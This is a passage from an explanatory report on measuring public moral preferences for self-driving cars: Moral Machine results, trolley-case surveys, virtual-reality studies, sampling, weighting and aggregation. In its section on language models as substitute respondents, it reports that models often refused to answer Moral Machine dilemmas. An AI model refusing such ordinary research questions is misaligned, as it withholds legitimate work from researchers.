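| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese players favoured the larger group less strongly than players anywhere else on the list, not that they were indifferent to how many people died. Similarly, if the AMCE for youth runs from 0.35 to 0.65, China's score of 0.10 corresponds to an AMCE of 0.38 and the American score of 0.63 to one of 0.54. Chinese players would then have spared the younger group 69% of the time and Americans 77%. On that estimate, players in both countries favoured the young, and their rates differed by eight percentage points.

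Almost no country reverses any of the main preferences, and even the weak preference for women appears in nearly every country. Awad and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging and think the search for a shared machine ethics "is not doomed from the start".

Agreement on the direction of each preference is enough only when all the relevant features favour the same group. In dilemmas that combine two features at random, the features conflict half the time. For example, if a car must hit either two adults or one child, people who want to save more lives and also want to save the young have to decide which matters more. Suppose two countries both give each person a weight of 2, but one adds 3 for a child and the other adds 1. The two adults count for 4 in both countries, while the child counts for 5 in the first and 3 in the second, so cars would save the child in the first country and the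 adults in the second.

### Classic trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered three versions of the trolley problem without cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three between June 2017 and March 2019. At least 200 people took part in each country.

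Switch is much like Foot's tram case, and Footbridge is Thomson's case of pushing a heavy man off a bridge. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five people, who survive only because the body of the one person on it stops the trolley. On average across countries, 81% of participants would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

In all 42 countries, people supported the sacrifice most in Switch and least in Footbridge. Awad and colleagues think this pattern reflects basic ways of thinking rather than local culture. But the level of support for each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. Support was higher in countries where people can easily find new friends and partners, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67. The researchers suggest that where relationships are hard to replace, people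 avoid opinions that might make them seem untrustworthy, such as being willing to sacrifice someone.

People everywhere seem to agree that pushing someone is worse than diverting a threat, but they disagree about whether pushing is wrong. Support for the push averages 51% and varies widely between countries, so a majority must support it in some countries and oppose it in others. Of the three cases, Switch is the closest to the choice a self-driving car might face. It has by far the most support, though nearly a fifth of participants would still let the five people die.

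These levels may also change over time. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that sacrifices like the one in Footbridge have become more acceptable in recent decades, with 45 to 60% of people born after 1990 accepting them. Their own participants were mostly young volunteers, so the 51% figure may be too high for the whole population.

### When people can choose equal treatment

Moral Machine players could not ask the car to ignore someone's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made people seem to want unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom one question about each feature, using samples that roughly matched the two populations. Half had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half could also say that cars should treat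 men and women equally.

The participants who had to choose whom to save gave much the same answers as Moral Machine players, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. But when treating men and women equally was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

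In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the creators of the Moral Machine object to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately, and fewer people would probably have chosen it. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question, with 843 Americans. With that wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained very high for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obey the law. If support for treating all ages equally fell by the full 27 points, it would still be about 53%.

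The Moral Machine's creators also had unpublished data from sliders that players could set after a session. There was one slider for each of the nine preferences, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the most common setting was the midpoint for sex, fitness, staying on course, pedestrians against passengers, and social status. It was not the midpoint for species, numbers, age or lawfulness. The setting for social status contradicted the players' own decisions, in which they had spared executives over homeless people.

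The sliders are weaker evidence on age than would be expected from the number of players. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference, based on the decisions she had just made, so a player who had saved children would find it already set towards children. Even if she moved it, the starting point could have influenced where she stopped. Sliders that started at the midpoint or at a random position would have been a fairer test.

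The two sides therefore disagree mainly about age. Both found that people want cars to consider how many lives are at stake and, when given the option to say so, don't want them to consider sex, fitness or status. Most people seem to prefer that the car save the child if it has to choose by age, but many would rather it ignored age, and someone can consistently hold both views.

"Treat them equally" is also too vague to be an ethical setting. A car could do it by tossing a coin, staying in its lane or hitting whichever person is less likely to die, and people who chose the same answer might disagree about which of these it should do. In an Australian survey reported in *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues offered a more precise option, a car that picks one of the possible outcomes at random. But they left out comparisons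 by age, sex, fitness and status, which they consider discriminatory, so their survey can't show how Australians think a car should treat children.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Moral Machine with representative samples in many countries, and newer surveys often measure something else. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), for instance, 1,032 Koreans chose between self-driving cars that differed in ethical logic, safety and who was liable for accidents. Their choices measure demand for the cars rather than agreement about whom the cars should spare.

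### What drivers did in virtual reality

The virtual-reality experiment at Osnabrück recorded the choices people made while driving, instead of their answers to questions. Bergmann and colleagues analysed data from the 189 participants who completed it. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) uses data from the same 189 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

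| Choice | What the drivers did |
|---|---|
| One adult or two, four or six adults | 7, 12 and 7 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group |
| A child or an adult | About 90% saved the child |
| A child or a kneeling adult | 79% saved the child |
| An adult or an elderly man | 72% saved the adult |
| Two adults in the road or one on the pavement | 85% drove onto the pavement |
| Three or more in the road or one on the pavement | About 92% drove onto the pavement |
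| Two people in the road or the driver | 52% drove into a chasm |
| Four people in the road or the driver | 63% drove into the chasm |
| Five to seven people in the road or the driver | About 70% drove into the chasm |

Most drivers also hit an adult on the pavement to save a child in the road, although adding a second adult to the pavement made a significant difference. One test used a kneeling adult to check whether drivers were only avoiding tall figures. Drivers still favoured the child, but less often, perhaps because they thought a car would injure a kneeling man more severely.

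These participants agreed about numbers much more than Moral Machine players did, partly because their task was simpler. The people in the first row were all similar-looking adult men standing in the road, so a driver had little to consider except how many there were.

The drivers agreed far less about self-sacrifice. Bergmann and colleagues classified 39% as altruists, who drove into the chasm every time, and 20% as egoists, who never did. Another 17% were switchers, who saved themselves from small groups but not from large ones. The remaining 24% followed no consistent rule.

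Faulhaber and colleagues fitted a single threshold to all the drivers. The best fit was a driver who saves herself if four people are in the road but sacrifices herself if there are five. Only seven drivers (3.7%) switched at that point. A car programmed with this threshold would follow the group's average but depart from the consistent choice of every altruist and every egoist.

The proportions might be different on a real road. The simulated car travelled at 36 km/h, and the screen went black before impact. Some participants said afterwards that the car seemed too slow to kill anyone, so a few of the egoists may have thought they were choosing injuries for other people over their own death. But nobody in a headset feels the fear of a real cliff, which probably made self-sacrifice easier. People's choices also depend on their role. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians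 and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a virtual-reality study by Kallioinen and colleagues in which passengers were less willing than pedestrians to send the car over a cliff.

### Whether a national average describes anyone

Self-sacrifice is an extreme case, but any average can conceal this kind of division. Suppose a country's players spare the younger group 75% of the time, which gives an AMCE of 0.5. Three very different populations could produce that figure:

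- Everyone leans towards the young and spares them in three dilemmas out of four.
- Half the people always spare the young, while the other half ignore age.
- Three-quarters always spare the young, while a quarter always spare the old.

The average describes every player in the first population but none in the other two. Researchers could tell the three populations apart because each session contains two dilemmas about age. The table shows the expected number of players in each population who spare the younger group in both dilemmas, in one or in neither.

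| Population | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards the young | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Half always spare the young, half ignore age | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| Three-quarters always spare the young, a quarter the old | 75% | 0% | 25% |

These patterns would be easy to distinguish with thousands of players per country, though researchers would have to account for the other features of each dilemma. The data already exist; for example, *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* builds a separate moral profile for each of 51,122 Moral Machine players who answered all 13 dilemmas, by counting how often the player's decisions followed each of several principles.

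A positive AMCE also doesn't prove that most people share the preference. If 40% of players always spared women and the other 60% spared men in 55% of dilemmas, the AMCE would be 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 in favour of women, even though most players leaned towards sparing men. This probably didn't happen with sex, because 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's participants saved women when they had to choose. The AMCE is more likely low because many people have only a slight preference for women, which other features easily outweigh and which most of them don't want a car to act on.

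*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) proposes a way to estimate the average and the disagreement together. Each person *i* in a group *g* has her own list of moral weights, which the model treats as a draw from a bell curve around the group's average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(wᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here wᵍ is the set of the group's average weights. Σᵍ describes how widely its members differ on each weight, and whether people who have one preference also tend to have another. The model uses the whole group's answers to improve its estimate for each person, which helps when each person has answered only 13 questions. As an illustration, the paper fits the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danes.

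Differences among people within a country can matter more than the country's average. Suppose the average extra weight given to a child over an adult is 3 in one country and 1 in another, and individual weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 in both. Then 23% of people in the first country and 40% in the second would favour the adult. If one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the second would give a child more extra weight than the person from the first 36% of the time. Only about 6% of the total variation would be between the countries.

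Those figures are invented, but 6% is in line with the 5 to 7% that Bautista and colleagues found for people's comfort with driverless cars and other uses of machines. Nobody seems to have published a comparable percentage for dilemmas, but the Moral Machine data give a rough indication. If countries spare the younger group between 68% and 83% of the time, the largest gap between countries is 15 points, while between 17% and 32% of decisions within each country go against the national preference. The 17% to 32% range overstates the disagreement, because some of those decisions come from people who usually favour the young but were swayed by a red light.

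Choices between car programs show more clearly that people disagree within countries as well as between them. Takaguchi and colleagues found that the most popular program was to save the most lives in the United Kingdom and to save pedestrians in Japan. But about 45% of participants in each country wanted something other than their country's favourite. Setting cars to save the most lives would suit a large minority in Japan and displease a large minority in the United Kingdom.

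These disagreements also don't follow familiar social divisions. Awad and colleagues found that players' age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each changed the strength of a preference by less than 0.1. On average, men and women gave similar answers, as did conservatives and progressives. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between individuals within these groups. That makes it harder to settle by bargaining, because no party or church represents the people who would spare the old.

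### Which preferences amount to a consensus

The table shows how well each of the nine preferences meets two of the meanings of consensus, near-unanimity and a stable majority. It can't fully reflect changes over time, because no one has put the same dilemmas to comparable samples several years apart.

| Preference | Shared by nearly everyone? | Stable majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans before pets | Not quite, as players chose pets in about a fifth of dilemmas | Yes |
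| More people before fewer | Yes in simple cases, but not if the passenger has to die | Probably |
| Younger before older | No | Only if people have to choose by age |
| Lawful pedestrians before unlawful | No | Doubtful, with 53% in one American sample |
| Higher status before lower | No | No |
| Fit people before large people | No | No |
| Women before men | No | No |
| Pedestrians before passengers | No | No |
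| Staying on course | No | Depends on whether the car can brake |

Saving the greater number is the strongest candidate for a rule that a country could adopt because its people believe in it. People favoured it in the Moral Machine game, on the sliders, in Bigman and Gray's questions and in virtual reality. The main doubt is whether they would still favour it when outcomes are uncertain, since players of the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a study in which people preferred a car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this produced the best result. Someone who would steer towards one person to save five might not want a car to do so when the outcome is uncertain.

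People agree most about what a car should ignore. At least 84% of participants in Bigman and Gray's American and British surveys wanted cars to disregard sex, fitness and status. That majority is much larger than any for saving the young, and it supports most of the German ban on using personal characteristics. People in some other countries may disagree. Southern countries had the strongest preferences for saving women and fit people in the Moral Machine, and nobody has offered their populations the equal-treatment option in a representative survey.

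A government could find a majority either for sparing the young or for ignoring age, depending on what it asked. If it asked whether a car should hit a child or an old man, most people would save the child. If it asked whether cars should consider age at all, a majority would probably say no, at least in the United States and the United Kingdom. A legislature has to decide something closer to the second question, but after a car has killed a child, people will ask something closer to the first.

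There is hardly any evidence on whether people would accept a procedure if they disliked its result. In their last study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that ignored personal features. This question is closer to a vote on a law than a dilemma is, but the participants were still choosing the result they preferred.

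## How to draw a representative sample and what to ask it

The largest survey about whom self-driving cars should spare relied on people who happened to visit a website. A government that wanted to follow its residents' mean ethical values would need its own survey of a representative sample. The wording of the questions shouldn't determine the answers.

### Volunteers and random samples

Survey researchers prefer a probability sample, in which they pick respondents at random, for instance from a population register, and know every resident's chance of selection. The Moral Machine's creators had no control over who played. According to Awad and colleagues, about 70% of players were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

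Awad and colleagues argue that their players resemble the internet users who are interested in self-driving cars and will probably adopt them first. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* supports this, reporting that younger men were consistently the most enthusiastic about the cars in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. Such a sample might satisfy a carmaker, but a mandatory setting would also affect people who never go online, such as an 80-year-old who crosses the road every morning. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat their data as the final word.

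Asking experts wouldn't solve the problem, because their priorities can differ from the public's. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared 175 people who work on AI with a census-matched sample of 743 Americans in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, a survey about AI in general. The practitioners prioritised fairness more often, while the census-matched group emphasised safety, privacy and performance. Even a sample that matches the census may not be representative, because many such samples consist of people who signed up to answer surveys for money.

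### What weighting can repair

Researchers can partly correct a lopsided sample through post-stratification. They divide respondents into groups and weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. For example, if too many of the people answering a question about sparing a child or an adult are young, researchers give each young person's answer less weight.

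| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the population | 30% | 70% |
| Weight of each respondent | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 |
| Would spare the child | 80% | 60% |

The raw figure is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%. The weighted figure is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66%. The correction costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 300 older people. A standard formula gives the size of an equally informative sample that needs no weights:

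effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here that is 1,000² / 1,762, or about 570 people. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 4.

Awad and colleagues weighted the answers of American players who had given their personal details to match the US population. They combined six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education into 300 cells, and took each cell's share of the population from census data. They had players in 280 cells, and the 20 empty ones covered less than 4% of the population. Weighting changed the preference for pedestrians over passengers but made little difference to the others, and the five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

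Weighting by age, sex, income and education can change an estimate only if these traits predict people's answers. In the Moral Machine they barely did, so stable estimates after weighting are little reassurance that the players resembled the rest of the population. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that weighting assumes players are similar to non-players of the same age, sex, income and education.

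Suppose the assumption is false in the example above. Only 20% of younger people and 10% of older people would answer an online survey about car crashes, and among everyone else, 70% of the young and 45% of the old would spare the child. The true shares are then 72% of the young and 46.5% of the old, or 54% of the population. The weighted figure of 66% is twelve points too high, and it would still be twelve points too high with a million volunteers, even though the margin of error would fall to about 0.1 points.

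The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has shown how little a huge sample of volunteers may be worth. The error in its average is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where f is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer. Take a country with 80 million adults, 400,000 of whom play an online game, so f is 0.005. If opinion is evenly split, σ is 0.5. A correlation of only 0.005, far too small for anyone to notice, produces an error of 3.5 points. A random sample of 200 people would typically be about that far off.

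Weighting has corrected unrepresentative samples before. In 2012 Wei Wang and colleagues polled Xbox users about the American presidential election. Although 93% of the respondents were men, the adjusted estimates came close to those of leading poll analysts. But Wang and colleagues knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which predict the next vote very well. Nobody seems to have found a similarly good predictor of whom people want a car to spare.

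Random samples have a related weakness, because many of the people selected don't reply. If 40% reply and 66% of them would spare the child, the true share could in theory be anywhere from 26% to 86%. The real error is usually much smaller, partly because the invitation needn't mention cars, which keeps people from declining out of boredom or distaste for the subject. Researchers also know whom they invited, so they can send interviewers to a random tenth of those who didn't reply. If 50% of these people would spare the child, the estimate for the whole population becomes about 56% (0.4 × 66 + 0.6 × 50).

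### Small regions

A national survey of 4,000 people might reach only 25 in a thinly populated region. If 20 of them would spare the child, the regional figure is 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Political scientists handle such small samples with multilevel regression and post-stratification. They fit one statistical model to the national data. The model predicts answers from traits such as age, sex and education, with an adjustment for each region. The researchers use it to predict the answer of every type of resident in every region, then weight these predictions by census counts.

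The model adjusts small regions cautiously. Suppose it would predict 66% for this region from its residents' traits alone. The region's estimate is a compromise between that prediction and the region's own answers:

estimate = B × 80% + (1 − B) × 66%, where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical difference between regions whose residents have similar traits, and s is the chance error in the region's own figure. If τ is 5 points and s is about 9.5 points, as it is with 25 respondents, B is 0.22 and the estimate is 69%. With 400 respondents, B would be 0.82 and the estimate 77%.

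This is sensible if the 80% is mostly due to chance. But if the region really is unusual, the model hides much of the difference that a regional setting is supposed to reflect, and the only remedy is to interview more people there. The model also doesn't correct for volunteers who differ from their neighbours, because it is fitted to those volunteers' answers.

Someone also has to decide what the region is. A town might belong to a small state, a language area that crosses state borders, a country, and one of the cultural groups of countries that Awad and colleagues identified. The table shows invented results for each.

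| Population whose values the town's cars follow | Respondents | Would spare the child | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 80 | 58% | 11 points |
| The language area | 1,000 | 71% | 3 points |
| The country | 4,000 | 64% | 1.5 points |
| The cultural group | 20,000 | 76% | 0.6 points |

If cars were to favour children wherever two-thirds of people wanted it, they would do so under the estimates for the language area and the cultural group, but not under those for the state or the country. The estimate for the cultural group has the smallest margin of error, but most of the group's members live elsewhere. Using it would also be partly circular, because the group is defined by its members' similar answers. The most defensible choice is usually the territory whose legislature regulates the cars, because its residents can vote to change the rule.

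A union of countries has to decide how much weight to give each member. Awad and colleagues discuss weighting countries by their number of players, equally, or by population, and find each option open to criticism. If 80% of people in Luxembourg and 60% in Germany wanted cars to spare the child, equal weighting would give an average of 70%, while weighting by population would give barely more than 60%.

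Researchers should also define who counts as a resident. The Moral Machine located players by their internet address, so a tourist in Rome probably counted as Italian.

### Headsets, viewpoints and timers

Virtual reality seems closer to a real crash than a questionnaire does, so people might answer differently in it. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tested this in two studies, mostly of students. In the first, 85 participants chose which of two figures a car should spare, using either a headset or an ordinary screen. Each made 20 choices in a realistic scene and 20 from text. The second study put 93 participants in headsets and varied the time they had to decide.

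Across all versions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. The headset made no clear difference. Participants saved elderly people more often in the realistic scenes of the second study, but some said they had needed longer to recognise them there, and may have mistaken them for younger adults.

Older experiments with trolley problems found much larger gaps. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers. In one experiment with 40 people, 95% sacrificed one person to save five in virtual reality, compared with 76% in text. In another, also with 40 people, 70% pushed a man off a footbridge in virtual reality, while only 20% endorsed doing so in a questionnaire. But the footbridge experiment compared what people did with what they judged to be right, so virtual reality may not explain the whole difference. For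 a national survey about cars, text and pictures are probably good enough, with a small virtual-reality study as a check.

The respondent's viewpoint and the time allowed to decide matter more. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked Americans whether a car should kill its only passenger or a single pedestrian. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to decide. The table shows how many chose to sacrifice the pedestrian.

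| Viewpoint | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% |

Overall, 21.5% of those who had to answer intuitively sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with time to deliberate. The size of this gap is doubtful because Frank and colleagues dropped people in the quick group who took more than seven seconds and people in the slow group who took less. This removed a quarter of the sample, and the remaining groups may have differed in more than the time they had. In a later laboratory study in Denmark, the software enforced the time limits and the researchers kept all 128 participants. Observers sacrificed pedestrians in 39% of quick decisions and 50% of slow ones, a smaller gap in the same direction. Sütfeld and colleagues found that limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened preferences about age,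 while about four seconds seemed to be enough time.

A timer suits research on drivers. People who are helping to write a rule months in advance should have as long as they like.

Observers' viewpoint isn't reliably neutral, though they may seem the natural choice for an impartial survey. In the online experiments by Frank and colleagues, observers answered much like passengers, perhaps because most participants often used cars. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people virtual-reality scenes in which a car had to endanger its two occupants or two pedestrians. When the alternative to hitting the pedestrians was a cliff, observers sided with the pedestrians, and their odds of preferring that the car go over the cliff were about five times those of passengers. If 30% of passengers had preferred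 the cliff, about 69% of observers would have.

In the same study, viewpoint made no clear difference when the car had to choose between children and adults, or between people in the road and people on the pavement. A survey therefore needs to vary the viewpoint mainly in questions that set passengers against pedestrians. It should assign viewpoints at random and publish the results for each, so that averaging doesn't conceal a preference for passengers.

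Small details of a picture can also have large effects. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front left seat to the back, the share of participants in the passenger's role who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45%. They suspect people held someone in the "driver's" seat partly responsible, although the car had no steering wheel. Robotaxi passengers usually sit in the back, so a survey that shows them in the front could understate how much protection people want for them.

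In another experiment by Frank and colleagues, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed normally. The researchers realised that participants may have thought the red light was for the car. The Danish study used clearer pictures, and there crossing on red multiplied a pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. Without the Danish study, the researchers might have reported that people want cars to protect jaywalkers.

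### Direct and indirect questions

Researchers can ask about a principle directly or infer it from people's reactions to cases. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, did both with 529 people, mostly university students in seven countries. For the indirect method, participants rated a driver's choices in 15 unavoidable crashes from one to five stars. Some believed the driver was human and others believed it was an AI, but the two groups gave almost the same ratings.

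Participants then rated one general statement about whether such drivers should be allowed to make ethical decisions. Three versions of the statement were about AI, and the table shows their average ratings next to the average for human drivers.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human drivers may make ethical decisions | 3.7 |
| Self-driving cars may, with no further instruction | 2.9 |
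| Self-driving cars may, according to your personal opinion and regardless of society's | 3.3 |
| Self-driving cars may, according to society and regardless of your own opinion | 2.8 |

Respondents gave nearly the same answer to the plain question as to the one about society. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko infer that people answer a direct ethical question largely by guessing what others think. If so, a survey that asks "Is it acceptable for cars to consider age?" may measure beliefs about public opinion. Adding "in your own view" to the question is an easy improvement.

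Someone can think a car made the right choice in each of 15 crashes and still object to machines having that power, so the remaining gap between the two methods doesn't prove that direct questions mislead. A legislature needs to know both what people think of the choices and whether they accept machines making them. It also needs to know whether people want equal treatment, which Bigman and Gray found most people chose once it was an option.

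A national survey shouldn't use people's moral judgments to screen out careless participants, as Caro-Burnett and Kaneko did. They included crashes in which the driver hit three people to save one or two of the same age, and they counted anyone who gave such a choice three stars or more as a bad respondent. This led them to exclude 37% of participants from some analyses. Some had surely clicked at random, but others may have believed that a driver shouldn't swerve into anyone. Bonnefon and colleagues instead asked factual questions, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and about 10% of participants got them wrong.

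The results also depend on how researchers pair the victims. Awad and colleagues expect that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age in the Moral Machine would roughly halve if researchers added dilemmas between two groups of similar age and counted them equally. When both groups are young, one of them dies whatever the player chooses, which pulls the rate of sparing the young towards 50%. A government comparing two surveys should therefore compare weights from a model of people's choices, and check that the dilemmas were similar.

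### From certain death to stated risks

The Moral Machine's dilemmas involved certain death, but people's answers seem to depend on how likely a death is. In the study by Kallioinen and colleagues, a car that spared two pedestrians sent its occupants either into a parked van or over a cliff. A typical participant had an estimated 99% probability of preferring to endanger the occupants when the car would hit the van, and 53% when it would go over the cliff. Participants apparently judged that people in a car would probably survive hitting a van. Pucci and Gagliardi list a set of four experiments in which people also became less willing to minimise total harm as the risk to the driver rose.

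A survey can use this sensitivity to measure weights. It could tell a respondent that braking leaves a child with a 50% chance of dying, and ask whether the car should swerve if that gave an adult on the pavement a 50% chance, then 60%, 70% and so on. Suppose she stops favouring the swerve at 70%. At that point the two options are equally bad for her, so

weight of child × 0.5 = weight of adult × 0.7

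and the child's weight is 1.4 times the adult's. If an adult has a weight of 10, she gives the child an extra 4. Engineers could use that number directly, whereas "75% would spare the child" doesn't tell them how much additional risk an adult should bear.

The calculation assumes that people multiply weights by risks, which many may not do. Researchers can check by repeating the question with the child's risk at 25%. A consistent respondent would switch at 35%. If most people switched at 60%, a single weight would describe them badly. Many people find percentages hard to compare, so it might help to show 25% as a picture of 100 crashes with 25 marked as fatal.

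### Language models as substitute respondents

Interviewing thousands of people takes months, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer thousands of dilemmas in an afternoon. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match human preferences from the Moral Machine more closely, and that the improvement follows a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in size shrinks the mismatch by the same proportion. If that proportion were 20%, a model a hundred times larger would have 36% less mismatch.

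A model that reproduced the Moral Machine's results perfectly could still misrepresent a population, because young, educated men were overrepresented among the game's players. Those results have been public since 2018, so models may have learned them from their training text, which would make them look better at predicting opinion than they are. To test this, researchers would have to compare the models' predictions with unpublished answers from a new random sample.

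The models also match some populations better than others. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), their moral judgements varied considerably with the language of the question. The models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when the researchers compared the answers in each language with the majority view of people surveyed in that language, so translation alone can't explain the gap. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) had already found that older models matched people less well outside well-represented languages. Models may therefore be least reliable as substitutes for survey respondents where a government has the least other evidence about its people.

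Scoring a model against the majority view also hides how much people disagree, which is what a survey most needs to measure. The answer "spare the child" counts as correct for a country where 51% agree and for one where 95% do, but people in the two countries might want very different settings. Asking the model the same question a thousand times doesn't help, because the spread of its answers needn't resemble the disagreement among people.

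*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that language models frequently refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms, and warns that the answers they did give may reflect ethical norms already present in the models. A government that relied on those answers could mistake an American or Chinese company's policy for public opinion.

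Models may still reduce the number of interviews needed. Researchers could have a model predict everyone's answer from census traits, interview a random sample, and correct the predictions by the average error in that sample. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with individual answers, 1,000 interviews would give an estimate about as precise as 1,100 interviews without the model. That gain is modest, and researchers would still need the 1,000 interviews. For now, models are probably more useful for finding confusing sentences in a draft questionnaire.

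### A specification for a national survey

The table describes a survey that a government could defend to people who dislike its result. The sizes are suggestions for a middle-sized country.

| Part of the survey | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | All residents aged 16 or over, including non-citizens and people who don't drive |
| Selection | Random draw from a population register, with extra invitations in small regions |
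| Size | 6,000 completed interviews, with at least 300 in each region |
| Contact | A paid invitation that doesn't mention cars, with a choice of web, paper or home interview |
| People who don't reply | Home visits to a random tenth |
| Questions of principle | Whether cars may consider numbers, age and lawful crossing "in your own view", with equal treatment as an option |
| Dilemmas | Twelve per person, with stated risks and no time limit |
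| Viewpoint | Passenger, pedestrian or observer, assigned at random |
| Wording | Two versions of every question of principle, each for a random half |
| Attention check | A factual question about the scene |
| Check on the medium | 300 randomly chosen respondents repeat some dilemmas in virtual reality |
| Acceptance | Whether respondents would accept the result if most people disagreed with them |
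| Estimation | Post-stratification for the country, and multilevel regression for the regions |
| Publication | The analysis plan before the first interview, then the questionnaire, code and anonymised answers |

After weighting, 6,000 interviews might be only as precise as a simple random sample of 4,000, which gives a national margin of error of about 1.5 points. The margin for a difference between the two wordings would be about 3 points. Detecting a change since an earlier survey requires a separate calculation and may require more people.

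The equal-treatment option should name a procedure, such as choosing at random between a child and an adult who face the same risk. The dilemmas should vary age even where the legal filter will later remove it as a factor. Respondents should also say how sure they are of their choices. In one of Kallioinen and colleagues' dilemmas, observers were much less confident than most pedestrians who had made the same choice, a difference that the choices alone would not have revealed.

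Researchers should first try out the questionnaire on small groups and ask them to explain each question in their own words. Jakesch and colleagues ran four such pilots, with 40 to 160 people each, and replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because participants hadn't understood it. A similar pilot might have revealed that the traffic light was ambiguous.

The government should also commit in advance to a rule for conflicting results. It could, for example, derive a weight from a preference only if a majority holds it under both wordings and from all three viewpoints. If 62% of people wanted cars to consider age under one wording and 47% under the other, the government would publish the finding as "between 47% and 62%", and the legislature would have to decide the matter without claiming that the public had already decided it.

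## How to combine many answers into one setting and write it into software

Suppose survey respondents say how many people crossing against the signal count for as much as one person crossing lawfully, and 60% say 1, 30% say 2 and 10% say 20. The mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.2. The median, the middle answer in numerical order, is 1. A car that followed the mean would hit three people crossing against the signal to spare one crossing lawfully, since 3.2 is more than 3. The 90% of respondents who said 1 or 2 would want it to spare the three.

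The mean also depends on which way researchers ask the question. If they ask what fraction of a lawful pedestrian an unlawful one counts for, the same people answer 1, 0.5 and 0.05, and the mean is 0.755. One lawful pedestrian then counts for only 1/0.755 = 1.3 unlawful ones, so the car spares two people crossing on red over one crossing on green. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that an average is meaningful only if the scale isn't arbitrary. Temperatures pass this test because averaging them in Celsius or Fahrenheit gives the same temperature. The answers about pedestrians fail it, but their median is 1 whichever way researchers ask.

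### Mean, median and majority vote

Using the mean gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. If the people who said 20 say 100 instead, the mean rises to 11.2, and the car hits eleven people crossing on red to spare one crossing on green. The median stays at 1 and would move only if at least half the respondents wanted a higher number.

More than half of respondents always think the median is not too high, and more than half think it is not too low. For a single trade-off, following the median therefore gives nearly the same results as a vote on each dilemma, except when many people are indifferent. If one person is crossing on green and one on red, a car set to the median treats them as equals. In a vote, the 60% who answered 1 would have no preference and the other 40% would all favour the person crossing on green, so the vote would be 40% to 0% for sparing her.

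The mean gives minorities some influence, but less than their numbers would suggest. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models two groups, each with a list of moral weights that all its members share, and averages the two lists in proportion to group size. The table applies this geometric model to a minority of 30%, assuming that all kinds of dilemma are equally common.

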